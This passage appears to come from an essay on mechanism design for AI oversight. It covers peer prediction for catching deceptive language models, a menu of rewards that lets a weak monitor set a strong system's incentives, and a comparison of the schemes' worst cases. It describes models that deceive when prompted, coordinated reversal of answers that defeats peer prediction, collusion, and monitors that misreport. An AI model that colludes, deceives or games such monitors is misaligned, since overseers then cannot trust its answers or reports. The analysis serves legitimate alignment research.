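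Qiu and colleagues report that, in other experiments, the scores separated honest participants from deceptive ones better when the participants were much larger than the expert. A judge's direct verdicts became worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

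They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can largely work out the answer alone, but a weak juror has to rely on the source. A misleading answer therefore harms the weak juror's prediction more, and the source loses more by giving it.

The results for individual pairs of models are less clear. The table shows how often a model's honest copy scored higher than its deceptive copy.

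| Expert | Participants | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | Qwen2.5-3B | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 81% |

The last expert was nearly five times the size of the participants but did only as well as the first, which was about one-eighth the size of the models it scored. A large gap in capability may help on average, but other things matter too.

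Detecting deception is also different from recognizing correct answers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction scores were negatively correlated with correctness, while direct verdicts by a judge of that size had the strongest correlation of any method compared. The correlation for peer prediction also varied by subject. When Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy across topics, it was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge.

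Two experiments varied the number of deceptive participants, which matters because honesty is guaranteed to be best only when the others are honest. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, a participant did better on the whole by switching to honesty, even when the other three were deceptive. So with a weak expert, honesty may score better than deception even when most participants are deceptive, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

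In most of these tests, the participants deceived because a prompt told them to. The trend with size also appeared for a model that had learned through RLHF to mislead people. Qiu and colleagues did not test systems that had learned to coordinate, and left protection against collusion as an open problem.

### A weak monitor that sets a strong system's rewards

A developer could also let one AI system choose the rewards of another. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models a strong system that has to pick a number. The best number for the developer, *θ*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the strong system sees it. The strong system prefers *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias.

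A weak monitor can't see *θ* but can see *b*, for example by reading the strong system's written reasoning. The monitor may also have a bias, *w*, so that it prefers *θ* + *w*. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the number picked and the number that party prefers.

The monitor chooses a reward that depends on the number the strong system picks. If the monitor can choose any reward, it will reduce the strong system's bias only to the level of its own. It sets a reward that falls by 2(*b* − *w*) for each unit the number rises, so the strong system picks *θ* + *w* and the developer loses *w*².

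Bergemann and colleagues show that the developer can do better by restricting the monitor to a menu. Each reward rule on the menu corresponds to a claim that the strong system's bias is *b̂*. The reward for a number *a* between 0 and 1 is −2*b̂a*, which exactly cancels a bias of *b̂*. The only other numbers the menu allows are two far outside this range. Their rewards are just high enough that the strong system would choose one of them if a false claim left it with a bias that pushes it past 0 or 1.

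Suppose the strong system's bias could be 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 and is actually 0.3. The monitor's bias is 0.1, and the two distant numbers are 1.8 and −0.8.

| What the monitor does | What the strong system picks | Monitor's average loss | Developer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks any reward it likes | *θ* + 0.1 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Reports 0.3 from the menu | *θ* | 0.010 | 0 |
| Reports 0.2 from the menu | *θ* + 0.1 if *θ* is below 0.9, otherwise 1.8 | 0.056 | 0.081 |

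If the monitor reports 0.2, it gets its preferred number nine times out of ten. The rest of the time, the strong system jumps to 1.8, and the monitor's loss from this outweighs its gain. Its best choice is therefore to report the truth. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for every bias of the strong system and for every monitor whose bias is within a bound that the developer knows. The developer then gets *θ*, the best possible result.

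The result assumes a lot of knowledge. The monitor must read the strong system's bias exactly. If it mistakes 0.3 for 0.2 and reports that honestly, the developer loses 0.081. The developer also needs a reliable bound on the monitor's bias, because the distant numbers must be far enough away to deter the monitor from misreporting. For a bound of 0.1, the upper number must be above 1.56. If the monitor's bias were actually 0.3, the menu with 1.8 would fail, since reporting 0.2 would lower the monitor's average loss from 0.090 to 0.066. The losses must also have the assumed shape, and the strong system must respond to the reward as predicted.

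The scheme gives the harder reasoning task to the monitor, which is the weaker system. The strong system sees *θ* and the reward before it chooses, so it faces no uncertainty, and its best number meets even the SOSP standard. The monitor has to predict what the strong system would pick for every *θ* under every reward, then weigh these cases by their probability.

A monitor that doesn't weigh cases by probability can't tell that the true report is best. It loses 0.01 by reporting 0.3, whatever *θ* is, but loses nothing by reporting 0.2 if *θ* is below 0.9. It can rule out reports of 0.1 and 0, because it always loses at least 0.01 with them. Its decision is much easier if it can choose any reward and can count on the strong system to choose well, because one reward then gives it exactly what it wants whatever *θ* is.

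The developer's decision therefore depends on how well the monitor reasons. The menu eliminates her loss of 0.01 if the monitor calculates averages correctly, but could increase that loss to 0.081 if the monitor doesn't. That is about as bad as ignoring both systems and always picking 0.5, which would give her an average loss of 0.083. Bergemann and colleagues describe their examples as deliberately stylized and haven't tested the menu on AI systems.

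### The developer's worst result

These schemes have different aims, but they can be compared by Li and Dworczak's criterion, which is the designer's worst result when players avoid only the strategies they can recognize as bad. Nobody appears to have applied it to these schemes, so this comparison is original and based on the definitions.

The table uses the payoffs from the examples and counts losses as negative. For peer prediction, it assumes that the developer gains 1 from each honest answer, loses 1 from each reversed one, and gets 0 if she doesn't ask. It also includes the earlier example in which a system earned partial credit for abstaining.

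| Scheme | If it works as intended | Worst result | A simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular rules | 0.25 | −0.5, if every undeserving speaker guesses right | 0, by rejecting everyone |
| Peer prediction with two models | 1 | −1, if both reverse their answers | 0, by not asking |
| Menu of rewards, with a true bias of 0.3 | 0 | −0.081, if the monitor reports 0.2 | −0.010, by letting the monitor choose freely |
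| Partial credit for abstaining | 0.8 | 0.6, if the system bluffs | 0.6, by giving no credit |

Partial credit for abstaining is the only one of these schemes that never leaves the developer worse off than its alternative would, though it isn't guaranteed to leave her better off.

The circular rules fail this test because Glazer and Rubinstein's guarantee depends on the speaker looking for a lie in one particular way. A speaker who can't solve the rules has no reason to reject an acceptable lie if he happens to think of it. Jakobsen's contracts similarly depend on the agent fearing the worst about anything he can't work out. An agent who merely can't compare two actions might take the one the designer wanted to obscure. Jakobsen also finds that the rules a designer can implement depend on the agent's attitude to uncertainty.

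In peer prediction, better reasoning doesn't help the developer, because reversing every answer is a model's best reply to another model that does the same. Even a perfect reasoner can't rule out reversing its answers without knowing what the other model will do. Better reasoning does help with the menu of rewards, where a monitor that weighs the cases by probability will report the true bias.

No published proof shows that any of these schemes guarantees the developer more than the best simple mechanism does when players avoid only strategies they can recognize as bad. She therefore needs a separate reason to believe that the players will behave as intended. For circular rules, she needs evidence that the system can't find an acceptable lie, and evidence about one model may not hold for the next. For peer prediction, she needs participants that are mostly honest and don't coordinate. Qiu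 and colleagues suggest choosing experts by testing them on questions with known answers. This test can show how well the scores detect the lies participants tell now, but not whether participants would coordinate on new ones once their training rewards it.
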